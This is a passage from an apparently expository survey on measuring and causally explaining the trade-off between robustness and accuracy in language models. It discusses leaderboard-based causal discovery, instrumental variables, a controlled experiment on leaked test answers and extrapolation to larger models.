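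Settings that gave more compliance tended to give less robustness, so tuning a method involves a trade-off between the two. But the paper's new method, DAT, was more robust than earlier methods at a given level of compliance, and it matched their robustness even when its compliance was close to the original model's. A better method can therefore improve on an older one in both scores at the same model size.

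Compliance differs from accuracy, and part of its link to robustness comes from how the two are scored. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for robustness and a zero for compliance. Researchers who want to know whether safety training harms knowledge or reasoning also need to test those abilities.

### Causal structure from released models

Experiments cost money, so some researchers instead look for a causal order in the scores of released models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores of over 1,500 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. It treats the base model as the confounder and analyses models fine-tuned from the same base together. Models in such a group have essentially the same size and pretraining, so neither can produce a correlation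 within the group.

They assumed that the six scores are linear mixtures of a few hidden skills, with the same mixture for every base, and that within each group every skill follows

zᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ · zⱼ + εᵢ

where the sum runs over the skills that affect skill i, and εᵢ is everything else. The weights w may differ between bases. Using models from four bases with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found three skills in a causal order, with general reasoning affecting instruction following and instruction following affecting mathematics.

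The method requires the ε terms to be independent. If some people fine-tune with better data, which helps both instruction following and mathematics, the two skills share a cause and the arrow between them may be wrong. Comparing models with the same base doesn't remove that problem. The order also depends partly on the sample. When Jin and colleagues added two 3-billion-parameter bases, the factor they had called general reasoning became a contrast between reasoning and instruction following, while the other two factors hardly changed.

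The researchers tested one causal link directly by fine-tuning three base models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. This is the most persuasive part of the work because it is an experiment. A control with 500 unrelated examples is important in a test like this, since any fine-tuning might teach a model to present its answers properly. The researchers suggest that some gains in mathematics after post-training reflect better instruction following rather than better reasoning.

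None of the six benchmarks measures robustness. An analyst could add one that does, but the result would still depend on the independence assumption, which is hard to believe for two scores on the same questions.

### Why a valid instrument is hard to find

Economists often use an instrumental variable when they can't run an experiment. An instrument is something that affects the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. If such a variable existed for accuracy, the effect of accuracy on robustness would be

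(change in robustness due to the instrument) / (change in accuracy due to the instrument)

Changing the random seed doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on robustness, even though nobody chooses a seed for its results. The seed changes the model's parameters, which determine both scores, so it can affect robustness without going through accuracy. Release date and a developer's budget have the same problem, and they also share causes with robustness. A shortage of processors might force a developer to build a smaller model, but the developer would probably also have to train on less text, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

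The problem appears in the code-writing models, where fine-tuning on ordinary data cut relative degradation by 13.6 points for each point of accuracy it added, and fine-tuning on altered data cut it by 18.4. If both kinds of fine-tuning were valid instruments for a single, constant effect of accuracy, the two ratios would differ only by chance.

Frauen and colleagues mention an instrumental-variable method for removing confounding during alignment, so instrumental variables have other uses in language-model development. When studying accuracy and robustness, it is usually easier to run the experiment than to justify an instrument.

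### Assigning a suspected confounder

When an accurate model turns out to be fragile, a plausible explanation is that test questions leaked into its training data. With released models, it is hard to know which questions leaked, and the leaked ones may differ from the rest in difficulty or popularity. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoids these problems by choosing which answers each model sees.

Singh wrote 2,048 groups of programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has a meaningless key and four possible values, and a private list gives the right value for each key. Nothing in the task reveals the right value, so a model without access to the list can only guess. Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters added to a model) for each model and language. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers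 to the rest. Every task therefore has one score with exposure to its answer and one without, both from adapters with training sets of the same size.

Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The table shows the gain from exposure, in percentage points, on the original task, a paraphrase, and a version with a restructured database or programming interface.

| Model and language | Original | Paraphrase | Restructured |
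|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. The effect of exposure on the accuracy drop is the gain on the original task minus the gain on the altered one. For paraphrases, this effect is less than half a point in every row, so a paraphrase test would not have revealed the leak. For restructured tasks, exposure increased the drop by 4.4 points for Mistral on Python and 5.1 for Gemma on SQL, and hardly changed it in the other two cases.

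If an analyst pooled exposed and unexposed models in those two cases, the more accurate models would have larger drops. This would look like a general trade-off, although leaked answers alone had caused it. The drops would differ partly because the unexposed models were already guessing and had no accuracy above chance to lose.

The difference between Gemma and Mistral on SQL is not an effect of size. The two models belong to different families, and Singh ran Gemma at a higher temperature (1.8 against 0.7) and with a stronger adapter setting. All the adapters used one training seed, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. Real leaks involve questions that a good model might have answered anyway, so the gain from them could be quite different.

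A researcher could assign other suspected confounders in the same way, including practice on exam-style questions, reworded training data and a larger model's outputs.

### From small models to large ones

Most academic experiments use models much smaller than the strongest commercial ones. According to König and colleagues, only further runs at a larger scale can show whether an effect also appears in larger models. One team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But such predictions often hold only for the same mix of training data, and conclusions about which data is best can change when other training settings do. If an ability appears only above a certain size, smaller models can't be used to study how much added robustness reduces it.

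There is some evidence that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy may change with model size. TRADES reduced accuracy only in the smaller MNIST network, and larger Pythia models were more robust to attack strings in a new position. These results suggest that tests on small models could overstate how much accuracy a large model would lose by being made robust, or understate how well its robustness would generalize. But these are only two cases, and the WideResNet results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

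An analyst can at least calculate how uncertain an extrapolation is. Suppose a robustness method changes accuracy by −3 points at 1B, −2 at 3B and −1 at 9B, each with the standard error of 0.63 from the grid. A straight line in log size predicts

- 0 ± 1.9 points at 27B
- +2 ± 3.6 points at 243B

The prediction for 27B includes losses of up to almost 2 points, and the one for 243B ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 5. Both also assume that the line stays straight, and three sizes are too few to establish that. Researchers could test the 27B prediction by recording it first and then running only the control and the robustness method at that size, with a few seeds each. This would take much less compute than a full grid of large models.
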